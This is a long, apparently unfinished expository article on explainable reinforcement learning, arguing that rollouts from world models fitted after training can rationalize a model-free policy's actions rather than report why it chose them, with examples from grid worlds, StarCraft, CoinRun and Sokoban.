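# Rationalization risk in world models fitted after training to explain model-free policies

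## How a world model is fitted to a finished policy and used to explain it

Reinforcement learning uses trial and error to train a program, called an agent, to act. The agent takes an action, its surroundings change, and it receives a number that scores the result. After many rounds, the agent may play a game or steer a robot well, but what it has learned is usually stored in the weights of a neural network, and nobody can tell from those weights why it took a particular action. Explainable reinforcement learning is the research field that tries to explain such actions.

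To explain an agent's actions, some researchers train a separate model to forecast what follows each action, run the agent forward inside the forecast, and give the predicted future as the agent's reason for acting. They might say, for example, that the agent turned left because turning left leads to the exit. If the agent didn't use a forecast to choose its actions, this explanation can be a rationalization that predicts the future correctly but gives the wrong reason for the action. The problem is easy to miss because the forecast may pass every test of accuracy.

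### States, policies and models

The usual formal setting is the Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a reward function that scores each action in each state, and a transition function that gives the probability of every possible next state. Van der Waa, van Diggelen and colleagues (2018), in *Contrastive explanations for reinforcement learning in terms of expected consequences*, use the example of an agent that must cross a small grid from the bottom left to the top right. Its state is its coordinates, plus whether a forest, a trap or a monster occupies a neighbouring tile. It can move up, down, left or right, but occasionally a move doesn't go as intended. Each step carries a small penalty, and a forest tile a slightly larger one. Landing in a trap or next to the monster ends the game with a large penalty, and reaching the goal earns a large reward.

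A policy, written $\pi$, is the function by which the agent turns what it observes into an action. Training looks for a policy with a high return, meaning the sum of future rewards with later ones discounted by a factor $\gamma$. Many algorithms do this through an action value $Q(s,a)$, the return to expect after taking action $a$ in state $s$. Q-learning, a standard algorithm that Saulières (2025), in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, uses to introduce the field, corrects its estimate after every step:

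$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\left(r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\right)$$

Here $r$ is the reward just received, $s'$ is the state just reached and $\alpha$ is the learning rate. The update doesn't predict $s'$, but uses it only after the agent has reached it. Once training is over, the agent takes the action with the highest value. Such a policy is model-free because it comes from reward or value estimates and the agent consults no explicit model of its environment when it acts.

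A world model, or dynamics model, is a learned function that predicts the next state from the current state and action. The survey *World Models* (2026) defines it as an internal predictive model, which an agent can use to evaluate plans, improve its policy, or train partly in imagination. Agents that work this way are model-based. This section concerns a fitted model, which researchers train to explain a policy. The policy never uses this model to choose actions, so the model is not internal in the survey's sense.

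### Fitting the model and running the policy inside it

Researchers first freeze the policy, so that every later query goes to the same function. They then let the policy act in the environment and save triples $(s_i, a_i, s'_i)$ of state, action and next state. These records leave out what the policy avoids, so a model that must also predict what would have happened if the policy had acted differently needs data from other behaviour. *From Foresight to Forethought* (2025), a robotics paper, applies the usual remedy by training its world model on demonstrations and on both successful and failed runs of the base policy, so that it can predict the results of bad plans as well as good ones.

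Then the researchers fit the model by minimising its prediction error over the $N$ saved triples. For a model $p_\varphi$ with parameters $\varphi$ that outputs probabilities, the standard loss is

$$L(\varphi) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log p_\varphi(s'_i \mid s_i, a_i)$$

and for a model $f_\varphi$ that outputs a single next state, it is the mean of the squared distances $\lVert f_\varphi(s_i,a_i) - s'_i\rVert^2$. The policy occurs nowhere in either expression. It influences which states and actions turn up in the data, and nothing else about it reaches the model.

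To explain an action in state $s_t$, one sets $\hat s_0 = s_t$, then repeatedly uses the policy to choose $a_k = \pi(\hat s_k)$ and the model to predict $\hat s_{k+1}$ from $p_\varphi(\cdot \mid \hat s_k, a_k)$. After $n$ rounds this yields a rollout, a sequence of predicted states and actions. Each prediction starts from the previous one, so small errors accumulate. For this reason, *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition* (Ruggeri, Russo et al., 2025) avoids dynamics models altogether and directly estimates, for each future time step, how likely an event is or how much reward the policy will collect.

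Most people learn little from a rollout in raw coordinates, so explanation methods usually also translate it into concepts and compare it with a foil, which is the "that" in "why this rather than that?"

### An answer in the first person

Van der Waa and colleagues describe the whole chain. Where nobody has the transition function in explicit form, they allow a separate machine-learning model to learn it in addition to the agent. They give no loss for that model, so the formula above is the textbook one and not theirs. (Ruggeri and colleagues later wrote that the method requires a fully known environment model. The 2018 text does not bear this out.)

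Their rollout keeps only the most likely next state at each step, so in a stochastic environment it shows just one of many possible futures. If each move on the grid goes astray one time in ten, a ten-step path with no mishap has a probability of $0.9^{10}$, or about 35 percent. The explanation leaves out the other 65 percent of cases, some of which may end in a trap. Ruggeri and colleagues make the same criticism.

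A set of classifiers $\mathbf{k}$ translates each predicted state into yes-or-no concepts such as "next to the monster" or "in the forest". Another function $\mathbf{t}$ predicts outcomes, which the developer has flagged as good or bad. The developers supply this vocabulary. According to the paper, the agent "only knows numerical rewards and its coordinates in the grid" and has no grounded knowledge of the monster as such.

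The treatment of the foil is the most elaborate part. A user might ask why the agent goes up and then right, instead of going right until it hits a wall and then up. The method turns the suggestion into a value function $Q_I$ that favours the user's actions, and adds it to the agent's own:

$$Q_f(s,a) = Q_t(s,a) + Q_I(s,a)$$

Applying the agent's normal rule for picking actions to $Q_f$ gives the foil policy. To train $Q_I$, the method rewards the suggested actions in simulation, with a weight $w = e^{-(d/\sigma)^2}$ that shrinks with the distance $d$ from the state the question was about. At $d = 3\sigma$ the weight is about 0.0001, so the foil policy follows the user's suggestions for a while and then drifts back to the learned behaviour. As printed, the reward for a suggested action contains its ordinary reward minus that of the learned action. This difference is negative whenever the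 learned action has the higher ordinary reward, so the stated purpose seems to need the opposite sign. The user therefore sees the learned policy compared with a temporarily changed version of itself. The method also needs the agent's action values, which not every policy has.

Finally, the method rolls out both policies in the same model and inserts the concepts and outcomes that appear on the learned policy's path but not on the foil's into a template. One template begins "For the next n actions I will mostly perform a", lists the situations ahead, and then describes what "this will cause me". These sentences are written in the agent's voice. The policy supplies the actions in them, but every other fact after the current state comes from the transition model and the classifiers.

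### A causal graph, a copied policy and a later action

In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Through a Causal Lens*, Madumal, Miller and colleagues (2019) build a sparser model, a graph whose nodes are quantities that matter in the task and whose edges are labelled with actions. People draw the graph by hand. Regression then fits one equation for each action and each quantity that the action affects, using transitions saved while the agent trains. The main example is a simplified version of the strategy game StarCraft II with four actions and nine state variables.

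Suppose a user asks why the agent built a supply depot instead of barracks. The system follows the graph from each action to the rewards, uses the equations to simulate the alternative, and reports where the two chains differ. In the worked example, the agent has one supply depot and the counterfactual calculation gives three. The system's answer is that building a depot is "more desirable" because the goal is to destroy more enemy units and buildings.

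The equations describe the environment and not the policy. A year later, the same group wrote in *Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2020) that the equations therefore show "why an action would be a good idea" and not why the agent chose it. The same limitation applies to any fitted world model.

One of the two components their remedy adds is a decision tree trained on saved state-action pairs to imitate the policy. The researchers cap its leaves at the number of actions, so the tree for the StarCraft policy has four leaves and three yes-or-no questions. To explain an action, the system takes the variables tested on the path to that action's leaf and keeps only those that also lie on the action's causal chain in the hand-drawn graph. In one example, the tree splits on the number of allied units and the number of barracks, but the explanation mentions only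 the allied units.

That filter is suspect because it is meant to remove variables that don't causally influence the action's effects, and a policy can still depend on such variables. If this policy did, the tree might have detected the dependence and the filter would have removed the evidence.

The other addition is a small recurrent network, a kind that reads sequences, with a hidden layer of ten units. It predicts a "distal" action, meaning the later action that depends most on the present one. For instance, the agent cannot train marines before it has built barracks. The output then says that the agent trains marines in order to enable an attack. The idea came from 240 explanations of agent behaviour written by participants, many of which mentioned a future action. The network's explanations therefore include a future action because human explanations do, not because anyone had looked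 inside the agents and found them computing one. The network learns which actions tend to come later in recorded play, and the words "to enable" present that pattern as the agent's purpose.

*Explainable Reinforcement Learning via a Causal World Model* (2023) learns the causal graph from data instead of relying on one drawn by hand, though someone must still specify the environment's variables in advance.

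None of these designs follows the procedure above exactly. Madumal and colleagues record their data during training, not after it, and fit the tree to a uniform sample of that data. Unless the early episodes are discarded, the tree imitates a mix of the finished policy and earlier, less skilled versions of it.

### Asking the policy or asking a copy

The two families differ in what they query. In van der Waa's rollouts, the agent's own selection rule picks the action at every simulated step. Sakai, Miyazawa and colleagues (2021), in *A Framework of Explanation Generation toward Reliable Autonomous Robots*, do the same inside a recurrent world model. They train this model alongside the policy but say that the two need not be learned simultaneously. To score a state, their system takes some random actions from it, lets the policy continue inside the model, and counts how often the path leads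 back through that state. High scores mark bottlenecks, such as the only doorway in a maze, and the explanation presents these as subgoals.

When the real policy chooses the actions in a rollout, each action is the one the policy would take in that state, so any error must be in the states. The error can still be large, because a world model that has drifted will generate states that never occur, and the policy will still output actions for them.

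An explanation drawn from a copy of the policy also inherits the copy's mistakes. *Distal Explanations* measures how often the tree correctly predicts the agent's next action. Across six environments, its accuracy ranges from 68 percent for a simulated two-legged walker to 97 percent in StarCraft. The tree explains single actions, but errors would add up if a copy were run for several steps. Over ten steps, if errors were independent, a copy with 97 percent accuracy would match the agent at every step about 74 percent of the time, and one with 68 percent accuracy about 2 percent of the time. Even a copy that always matched the agent could compute its actions differently.

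### Recent systems

Explaining an action by its expected results has always been a less common approach. In a survey of work up to 2024, Saulières counts 31 papers that do this and 54 that point to important features of the input. Only some of the 31 involve a learned model of the environment.

Searches for work from 2025 and 2026 found few systems that fit a world model to an existing policy in order to explain it, though several are similar. *Learning Nonlinear Causal Reductions to Explain Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025) is perhaps the closest. It randomly perturbs a trained policy's actions, measures the effect on total reward, and fits a simplified causal model to the results. Because that model predicts reward rather than the next state, it explains why the policy did well or badly more than why it acted as it did. The robotics paper *From Foresight to Forethought* fits a world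 model partly to a base policy's runs, but uses it to steer the robot rather than to explain the policy.

Others deliberately avoid the fitted model. Elashkin and Grumberg (2025), in *STACHE*, search exhaustively for the smallest change to the state that would change the policy's action, citing the fidelity gaps of surrogate models. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Decisions in Self-adaptive Systems* (2026) takes a finished policy that moves rental bikes between stations and tries other actions from the same state, apparently in the simulator itself. Singh, Alabdulkarim and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models*, explain a model-based agent with models trained alongside it, and doubt that an outside explainer could easily approximate what the agent expects.

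### What a rollout may be taken to claim

Suppose the model predicts that the agent on the grid will go up, then right, and reach the goal without meeting the monster. The caption reads, "I am going up because that keeps me away from the monster." A reader can interpret this caption in at least four ways.

It may be a claim about what will happen. Then it is a forecast, and anyone can check it by letting the agent run.

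The world model's prediction may be a claim about what the agent expects. A Q-learning agent has an expectation of a kind, its estimate of the return, but this is a single number, and a low value could mean either a trap or a monster. *Explaining an Agent's Future Beliefs through Temporally Decomposing Future Reward Estimators* (2024) addresses this by estimating the next $N$ rewards separately, and presents these estimates as the agent's beliefs about the future. The word "beliefs" has some justification for a value-based agent, because its training produces value estimates, but much less for a series of grids predicted by a separate network.

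A caption may also describe what the agent aims at. In *Intention-aware policy graphs*, Gimenez-Abalos, Alvarez-Napagao and colleagues (2024) fit a probabilistic graph to the behaviour of an opaque agent and compute from it a number for each intention. They use these numbers to answer "what do you want to do now?" with, for example, "deliver soup". One can defend this answer as shorthand for where the behaviour reliably leads, and read that way it needs no evidence from inside the network. The "goal" in Madumal's StarCraft sentences comes instead from the reward nodes of that model's graph, so it is what the designers rewarded.

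The last reading, and the most natural one given the word "because", is about what made the agent act. This is the decision basis, meaning the input features and internal computation that determine the policy's action. The agent may have gone up because the monster was near, or because it always goes up from the left-hand column. A rollout records which action the policy returned in each state, but not what about the state led to that action.

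Van der Waa and colleagues move between these readings within a few lines. Their simulation produces a forecast, but they write that it shows users which outcomes the agent expects and that it can serve as an argument for why the agent behaves as it does. They also criticize an earlier method for covering only what an agent does and not why. It may be sound to infer a particular agent's reasons from the forecast, but showing this would require evidence that the simulation can't provide.

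### Faithful, plausible, rationalized

An explanation is faithful if it correctly reports the decision basis, and plausible if people find it convincing. An explanation can have either property without the other. For example, a list of ten thousand weights and activations may be perfectly faithful but convince nobody. Saulières reports a similar pair from the literature on evaluation: fidelity, the match between an explanation and the model's decision-making process, and persuasibility, which concerns user satisfaction.

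From here on, "rationalization" means a plausible account of an action that is produced without regard to the action's decision basis and presented as the reason for it. A rationalization can still be true, since the monster may really have caused the agent's action, but the caption would then be correct only by chance.

"Rationalization" also has an older, more positive meaning in this field. In *Rationalization*, Ehsan, Harrison and colleagues (2017) introduced "AI rationalization" as a method of explaining an agent's behaviour as if a human had performed it. They recorded twelve people thinking aloud while playing the arcade game Frogger, built a grammar from 225 of their remarks, and trained a translation network to turn game situations into similar sentences. The network produced a sentence that fitted the situation 69 to 80 percent of the time, depending on the map. This score does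 not measure whether the sentences gave the agent's reasons, and was not intended to. The network's input even includes the state that follows the action, which the agent had not yet seen when it chose.

Ehsan and colleagues write that their rationalizations need not reflect the true decision-making process, and they recommend other techniques where accuracy matters. The follow-up, *Automated Rationale Generation* (2019), repeats that rationales do not literally expose a system's inner workings. The researchers wanted quick, human-sounding accounts for people who work alongside a machine, and they labelled them as such. A rollout from a fitted world model comes with no such caveat, and its accuracy about the future makes it look more rigorous than a rationale.

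## Why the same predicted future fits policies that decide on different grounds

Even with a better world model, a rollout would not show what the policy based its actions on. This limit comes from how rollouts are computed, and it means that policies that decide in quite different ways can have the same predicted future.

### What enters a rollout

Write a rollout as $\tau = (s_0, a_0, s_1, a_1, \dots, s_n)$. Its probability, given the starting state, is

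$$P(\tau \mid s_0) = \prod_{k=0}^{n-1} \pi(a_k \mid s_k)\; p_\varphi(s_{k+1} \mid s_k, a_k)$$

where $\pi(a_k \mid s_k)$ is the probability that the policy picks action $a_k$ in state $s_k$, and $p_\varphi$ is the fitted model. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, uses the same product for an agent in its real environment, with the true transition function in place of $p_\varphi$.

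The policy contributes one number per step to a rollout's probability, and only for states on the path. If two policies agree in those states, they give the rollout the same probability, whatever they would do elsewhere. Cifuentes gives a small example in which five states lie in a row and a step off either end returns the agent to the middle. Two policies both try to stay in the middle and differ only in the two end states, where one walks back and the other steps off the edge. The history in which the agent moves one step right and then one step back has probability $p_R\,p_L$ under both policies, where $p_R$ and $p_L$ are the chances that a move right or left succeeds.

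The parameters $\varphi$ occur only in the second factor, so replacing the fitted model can completely change the predicted future, and the explanation with it, without changing the agent's policy $\pi(a \mid s)$. In a model-based agent, the policy also depends on the model's parameters, written $\pi_\varphi(a \mid s)$, so a different model can lead to a different action. A reader can't tell from a rollout alone which kind of agent it came from.

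### Three policies in a corridor

Suppose a corridor has seven cells, numbered from left to right. The agent starts at cell 4 and can step left or right. In training the coin is always at cell 7, and the episode ends when the agent reaches it. The state consists of the agent's cell and the coin's cell.

Policy A compares the two positions and steps towards the coin. Policy B always steps right. Policy C searches through possible sequences of steps from the current cell, finds the shortest one that ends at the coin, and takes its first step. A and B are reactive policies, which map an observation to an action without computing any future states, while C does compute them. A network with no explicit model or search procedure might still learn to do something similar to C's search internally, which is called implicit planning.

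In a world model fitted to the training runs, a rollout from cell 4 shows the agent moving to cells 5, 6 and 7 and collecting the coin. Every factor in the product is 1, so the rollout has probability 1 for all three policies. If the floor were slippery and steps sometimes failed, this probability would be lower by the same amount for all three. The caption might read, "I am stepping right because that leads to the coin."

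| Policy | What its action depends on | Coin at 7 | Coin at 2 | Is the caption right about the decision? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, steps towards the coin | which side the coin is on | right | left | in part: the coin matters, but A computes no path |
| B, always steps right | nothing in the state | right | right | no |
| C, searches for a route | the route it finds | right | left | yes |

The agent still has a decision to make in 42 combinations of agent and coin position, and the rollout covers three of them. A and B disagree in the 21 combinations where the coin is on the agent's left, and training never visits any of these. Moving the coin to cell 2 exposes the difference. This test doesn't require a world model, only showing the policy the changed state and seeing which action it returns.

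Changing the state cannot separate A from C, because the shortest route to the coin in a corridor always begins with a step towards it. The two policies therefore agree in all 42 cases. Adding walls and detours would expose a policy that merely steps towards the coin, since it would get stuck where a searching policy goes round. But one could then write the searching policy's action for every state into a table and build a new policy that looks up its actions there. It would match the search everywhere without computing any future. Such a table exists for any finite environment, so testing on states alone cannot prove that a policy searches. Success on many new levels of a rich game can still make some kind of search more believable, because the table would be far too big for any network. To separate A from C, one has to intervene inside them. If someone added a wall between cells 4 and 5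 to C's internal map, C would no longer find its route, but A has no map to alter.

In a sense, the caption for policy B is true of how the policy came about, because training rewarded steps to the right for leading to the coin. If the coin had always been at cell 1 in training, the resulting policy would presumably step left. But B still steps right if someone puts the coin at cell 1 now, and readers will take the caption to be about B's current step.

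### An agent that runs past the coin

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents that behave much like policy B. They used CoinRun, a platform game with computer-generated levels. The agent starts on the left and must get past enemies and obstacles to a coin, the only source of reward. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall. The agents were feedforward networks that saw only the current frame, and they trained on 100,000 levels for 200 million steps. When the researchers then moved the coin to random reachable places, the agents generally ignored it and ran competently to the end of the level.

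A world model fitted to the training runs could have correctly predicted that this agent would clear the obstacles and reach the coin. Its predictions could have remained correct on thousands of new levels, as long as the coin stayed at the end. But the caption "I am jumping because that gets me to the coin" would still have misstated why the agent jumped.

Even when the coin is moved, the outcome alone can mislead. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, repeated the experiment and tested their agent on 50,000 such levels. It got the coin in 59.13 percent of them, while a script that only cycles through rightward moves got it in 55.50 percent. So an agent can collect the coin more often than not without aiming for it. Armstrong and colleagues think it plausible that the 3.63-point difference comes from avoiding monsters and lava. Their paper is mainly about a proprietary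 remedy, but these two figures don't depend on it. Langosco and colleagues instead compared their agent with a policy that can't see the coin, and report that their agent missed the coin less often. The coin may therefore have had some weak influence, and "always goes right" only approximates what these agents do.

The goal "go to the wall" would also have fitted the training levels, because the coin was always next to a wall. To test this, Langosco and colleagues made the end wall permeable. The agent ran straight through it all 114 times it got there. Before that experiment, three accounts of the agent's aim (reaching the coin, reaching the wall and moving right) fitted the same rollouts.

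They also looked at the agent's value estimates. Their training method produces an "actor", which is the policy, and a "critic", which estimates how much reward to expect from a state. Across 950 images, the critic's estimate was much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and a visible coin made no discernible difference. In the levels with the permeable wall, the estimate peaked just before the wall, but the actor kept running. An explanation built from the critic would have wrongly named the wall as the actor's goal. This is a problem for methods that present value estimates as the agent's beliefs about the future, because in this type of agent the critic shapes the policy during training but only the actor picks the action.

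The ambiguity also arises with features other than position. In another experiment, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then offered it a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It went for the gem 89 percent of the time. Before that test, nobody watching the agent could have told whether it was following colour or shape.

Fairly little variety in training is enough to change the result. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in 2 percent of training levels, the agents became much better at going for it. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports a separate replication in which agents trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost 20 percent of the level learned to find coins anywhere. On ordinary levels, with the coin at the end, rollouts of an agent trained with the 2 percent could look much the same as rollouts of one trained without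 them, although the coin matters far more to the first agent's decisions.

### What a value estimate leaves out

*What Did You Think Would Happen?* (Yau, Russell and Hadfield, 2020) argues the broader claim that no method applied after training can recover which future states an agent expects when it prefers one action to another. Its Theorem 1 states that in any environment with several optimal policies, a post-hoc interpretation is impossible "due to value ambiguity".

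The proof is a counterexample with two routes. From the start $s_0$, action $a_0$ leads to $s_1$ and action $a_1$ leads to $s_2$, and neither step earns anything. From $s_1$, action $a_0$ ends the episode with a reward of 2 and $a_1$ ends it with a reward of 1. From $s_2$ the rewards are the other way round. Without discounting, the optimal values at the start are

$$Q^*(s_0,a_0) = Q^*(s_0,a_1) = 2$$

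so an agent that values $s_0$ at 2 might be heading down either route. The number is the same in both cases.

The argument is sound, but it shows only that one can't infer a future from a single value estimate, which is a narrower conclusion than the theorem's. If one also has the full policy and the true dynamics, which rollout methods try to approximate, one can query the policy at $s_0$. If the answer is $a_0$, the agent will reach $s_1$, take $a_0$ again and collect 2. If the policy breaks ties at random, each route has a probability of one half, and repeated simulation will show this. With a perfect model, the forward simulation of van der Waa and colleagues, which Yau and colleagues criticize, gets the agent's actual future right.

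Simulation can't recover the futures from which an agent learned its values. Suppose a second agent learned in a version of this environment with the routes swapped, so that $a_0$ led from $s_0$ to $s_2$ and $a_1$ led to $s_1$. Its value table would be identical to the first agent's. If both agents are then placed in the original environment and break ties by the same rule, they have the same policy and the same rollouts. But the second agent's value of 2 for $a_0$ comes from episodes that passed through $s_2$, while the rollout passes through $s_1$. Full access to the policy and the environment's current dynamics doesn't reveal this difference, because neither contains the training history.

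Yau and colleagues list less artificial causes of such mismatches, including randomness in the environment, differences between training and deployment, biases in the learning method, and replay buffers (stores of past experience that many algorithms reuse). Their remedy is to record the expected states during training, in what they call a belief map.

The theorem therefore doesn't rule out post-hoc forecasts of what an agent will do, but it is a reason not to present such a forecast as what the agent learned to expect. Neither the forecast nor the learned expectation is what the agent bases its decisions on, and Yau and colleagues write that they don't try to understand the internal computations that lead to a value. When a tabular Q-learning agent acts, it only compares stored values and doesn't use the future states that once went into them.

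### Inferring a goal from complete behaviour

A caption about the coin is perhaps best understood as a claim about the agent's aim. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) shows that an observer can infer little about an agent's aims from its behaviour, however much of it they see. The paper is about human preferences, but its argument applies to any policy.

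Armstrong and Mindermann divide an agent into a reward function $R$, which represents what the agent wants, and a planner $p$, which turns a reward function into a policy. The planner includes all of the agent's competence, mistakes and biases. A pair $(p,R)$ is compatible with an observed policy $\pi$ if $p(R)=\pi$. They assume an observer who knows the whole policy and environment perfectly, which is far more than a rollout provides.

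Even this observer can't rule out any reward function, because a planner that returns $\pi$ whatever reward function it receives is compatible with all of them. Two other pairs of planner and reward function are nearly as simple to construct. The first combines a greedy planner, which always picks the best immediate reward, with a reward function $R_\pi$ that gives 1 for the action $\pi$ would take and 0 for any other. The second combines a planner that always picks the worst immediate reward with the reward function $-R_\pi$. For policy B in the corridor, all three pairs produce the same steps, but they describe an agent that steps right and wants nothing, an agent that likes stepping right, and an agent that hates stepping right and always does what it hates most.

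Armstrong and Mindermann argue that a preference for simple explanations doesn't exclude the last of these, even though most people would dismiss it as needlessly odd. One can construct the odd pairs from the policy with a few extra lines of code, so they are among the shortest descriptions available. Any sensible pair $(p,R)$ also has a counterpart $(-p,-R)$ of about the same length with the opposite goal. These results are only partly formal, since the length of a description depends on the programming language, and there is no agreed definition of a reasonable language. In practice, people add their own assumption that an agent is fairly good at getting what it wants. This may be fair for a trained policy, but they can't derive it from the observations.

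Observing the CoinRun agent in more environments can help distinguish between explanations that fit its earlier behaviour. Langosco and colleagues compare their result to a known problem in inverse reinforcement learning, the field that infers rewards from behaviour. Two reward functions may fit everything seen so far but favour different actions in a new environment, as "get the coin" and "go right" do once someone moves the coin. Armstrong and Mindermann describe an ambiguity that remains even after every state has been observed, like the one between A and C in the corridor. Both results concern the policy only as a function from states to actions. A neural network also has weights and activations, and examining them gives a researcher evidence that neither a rollout nor a complete record of behaviour contains.

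### Predicting an agent that does not plan

An agent may not have considered its next moves in advance, even if a rollout predicts them very well. In *Predicting Future Actions of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Chung, Niekum and Krueger (2024) compared planning and non-planning agents in a way that tests whether accurate prediction implies such foresight, though they were interested in prediction for safety.

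The environment was Sokoban, a puzzle in which the agent pushes four boxes onto four targets. The agent can't pull boxes, so one careless push can make a level impossible to finish. Four agents each trained on 25 million transitions.

- MuZero plans explicitly. It learns a world model, tries out many futures in it with a procedure called Monte Carlo tree search, and takes the action that the search visits most.
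- Thinker also has a learned world model, but it learns for itself how to use the model for planning.
- DRC is a recurrent network with no world model. Chung and colleagues class it as an implicit planner because its behaviour resembles planning; for example, it performs better with more time to compute.
- IMPALA is a model-free actor-critic agent, here without any recurrent component. They class it as non-planning.

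One task was to predict the agent's next five actions, with credit only if all five were right. The other was to predict whether the agent would stand on a certain floor tile within five steps. Chung and colleagues had painted this tile blue at random, and it had no effect on the game. For both tasks, they trained a separate predictor network on up to 50,000 transitions from the finished agent. The predictor received the current state and action, plus one of two kinds of extra information. The "inner state" approach added information from inside the agent, which was the most visited plan in MuZero's search, all of Thinker's simulated futures, or the hidden activations of DRC and IMPALA. The "simulation-based" approach, used only for DRC and IMPALA, added a five-step rollout of the agent in a learned world model.

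Although Chung and colleagues trained that world model alongside the agent, it resembles a model fitted after training in that neither DRC nor IMPALA used it to choose actions.

With the full 50,000 transitions, access to MuZero's real plan raised the accuracy of predicting its actions from 40 to 87 percent. Hidden activations gave only a moderate improvement for DRC and IMPALA. But when the predictor received rollouts instead, it predicted both agents better than it predicted MuZero and Thinker from their real plans. This was true over five steps even for IMPALA, which has no known plan.

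This makes sense given the rollout formula. The world model was very close to the real game, so each step of the rollout queried the actual policy in almost exactly the state it was about to reach. A plan is a less certain guide to what comes next, because MuZero searches again at every step and may abandon the sequence it ranked highest at the previous one. Rollouts are accurate because they query the policy repeatedly, which works equally well whether or not the policy looks ahead.

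The comparison isn't quite like for like, because Chung and colleagues did not run rollouts for the planning agents. The label "non-planning" is also based on the type of algorithm and how such agents usually behave, and nobody in this study examined IMPALA's network for traces of a plan. Finding a plan there would weaken the example somewhat, but not the corridor argument. Chung and colleagues also caution that hidden activations might help because they contain plans, or just because they describe the current state in a tidier form that is easier to learn from.

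Hidden activations did not help to predict whether DRC or IMPALA would step on the blue tile, probably because the tile has no bearing on reward and the networks can ignore it. Predictions from rollouts were excellent. Chung and colleagues had trained the world model with an extra loss so that it would reproduce every visible feature of the state, relevant or not. An explanation method could therefore produce the sentence "I am going up because that takes me to the blue tile". The sentence would be correct about the tile and the route, but the tile would probably have played no part in the decision.

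They then made the world models worse in three ways. In one setting, they cut the model's internal channels from 128 to 32. The smaller model's predictions lost the blue tile and, in one example, showed a box passing through a wall. In another, they replaced a quarter of the agent's actions with doing nothing. The deterministic model couldn't represent this, and the agent gradually faded from its predictions. In the last, they displayed the character up to one step from its true position, and it vanished from the predictions.

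Action prediction accuracy generally fell less for the planners' real plans than for the rollouts of DRC and IMPALA. Chung and colleagues suggest that a plan can still guide actions when its predicted states are poor, because the search mainly depends on good estimates of value and reward. A simulated agent, by contrast, has to respond to images unlike any in its training. Results for the blue tile were mixed.

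The small model also illustrates the point about swapping models. DRC and IMPALA solved Sokoban levels about as well in that setting as in the normal one, since their policies don't use the world model. Their rollouts had become less reliable, but their play had not. (In the other two settings the game itself had changed, so they don't allow this comparison.)

### Whether capable agents must contain a world model

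A serious objection to this argument is that if every capable agent has to learn a model of its environment, a fitted model may be an outside copy of one the agent already has, and its rollouts may be close to the agent's own expectations. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel et al., 2025) proves the premise of this objection.

Their agents are goal-conditioned, which means that the policy receives a goal along with the current state. Goals can consist of several subgoals in sequence, and the number of subgoals is the depth $n$. The agent need not be perfect. For every goal up to depth $n$, its chance of success must be at least $1-\delta$ times the best possible chance. The environment must be finite, fully observable and unchanging, with every state reachable from every other. Theorem 1 then states that the policy alone determines an estimate $\hat P$ of each transition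 probability $P$, with an error of at most

$$\left|\hat P - P\right| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

For a transition that happens half the time, an agent with $\delta = 0.1$ and goals of depth 50 gives an estimate within about 0.11 of the true probability. At depth 1,000, the estimate is within about 0.02.

The proof estimates how often action $a$ in state $s$ leads to $s'$ by giving the agent a goal that it can achieve in either of two ways. It can begin with one action and then, over 100 tries of $a$ in $s$, land in $s'$ at most $k$ times, or it can begin with a different action and land there more than $k$ times. The agent's first action shows which way it has chosen. The test is repeated with larger and larger $k$, and if the agent switches at around $k = 30$, the probability is about 0.3. Cifuentes has since extended the result to policies that act partly at random and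 to environments that the agent can't fully observe, and shown that a smaller range of goals is enough.

One reply to the objection is that the theorem applies only to agents that can pursue a great many different goals on request. Neither the CoinRun agent nor policy B takes a goal as input, so neither can be offered these bets. Richens and colleagues also prove that agents concerned only with the immediate next state need no world model. Even if such an agent is optimal, its policy gives no information about the transition probabilities. The objection is stronger for more general agents. The policy of a robot that follows any instruction may well encode much of what a fitted model would contain.

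A policy can encode a world model without using it in a given choice. Richens and colleagues write that their theorem proves that a world model exists in the policy, "not its specific use (e.g. for planning)". They define a world model as any sufficiently accurate approximation of the transition function, which leaves open whether the agent consults it when it acts. They add that their method recovers the true dynamics of the environment, not the subjective model, if there is one, from which the agent generates its actions. Other authors use the term "world model" even more loosely, and *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) calls its meaning "surprisingly ambiguous". An agent might also plan with its model on hard problems but act from habit on easy ones, much as a chess player who can calculate ten moves ahead may play the opening from memory. The evidence that some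 model-free networks plan internally comes from experiments on their activations.

Suppose we give policy C in the corridor a goal input, so that it can search for a route to any sequence of cells, and then copy all its answers into a table indexed by state, history and goal. C uses its model to choose every step, while a policy that uses the table only looks up the answer. The procedure of Richens and colleagues takes only the policy as input, so it extracts the same world model from both.

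## What the fitted model, the caption and the reader add

In the corridor, the fitted model was right about the environment. Real fitted models make errors, which add details to an explanation that come from neither the policy nor the environment. Someone then has to choose which part of the forecast to show and write a caption for it, and readers draw further conclusions of their own.

### The turn the agent never takes

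Suppose a delivery robot always turns left at a certain junction, and a user asks why it doesn't turn right. The explanation depends on the fitted model's prediction of what follows a right turn, but the saved runs contain no right turns there. The training loss is an average over saved transitions, so it doesn't depend on this prediction. One network may predict a collision and another a clear road, with the same loss. If researchers use the network that predicts a collision, the caption reads, "I turn left because turning right leads to a crash." With the other network, the robot seems to have passed up a clear road. The robot's policy is the same in both cases, and the explanations differ because the networks generalize differently from other junctions.

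A little exploration helps less than one might expect. If the robot passes the junction 10,000 times and turns right at random 0.1 percent of the time, the data contain about ten right turns. Suppose half of all right turns really end in a crash. The standard error of the estimated crash probability is then

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{10}} \approx 0.16$$

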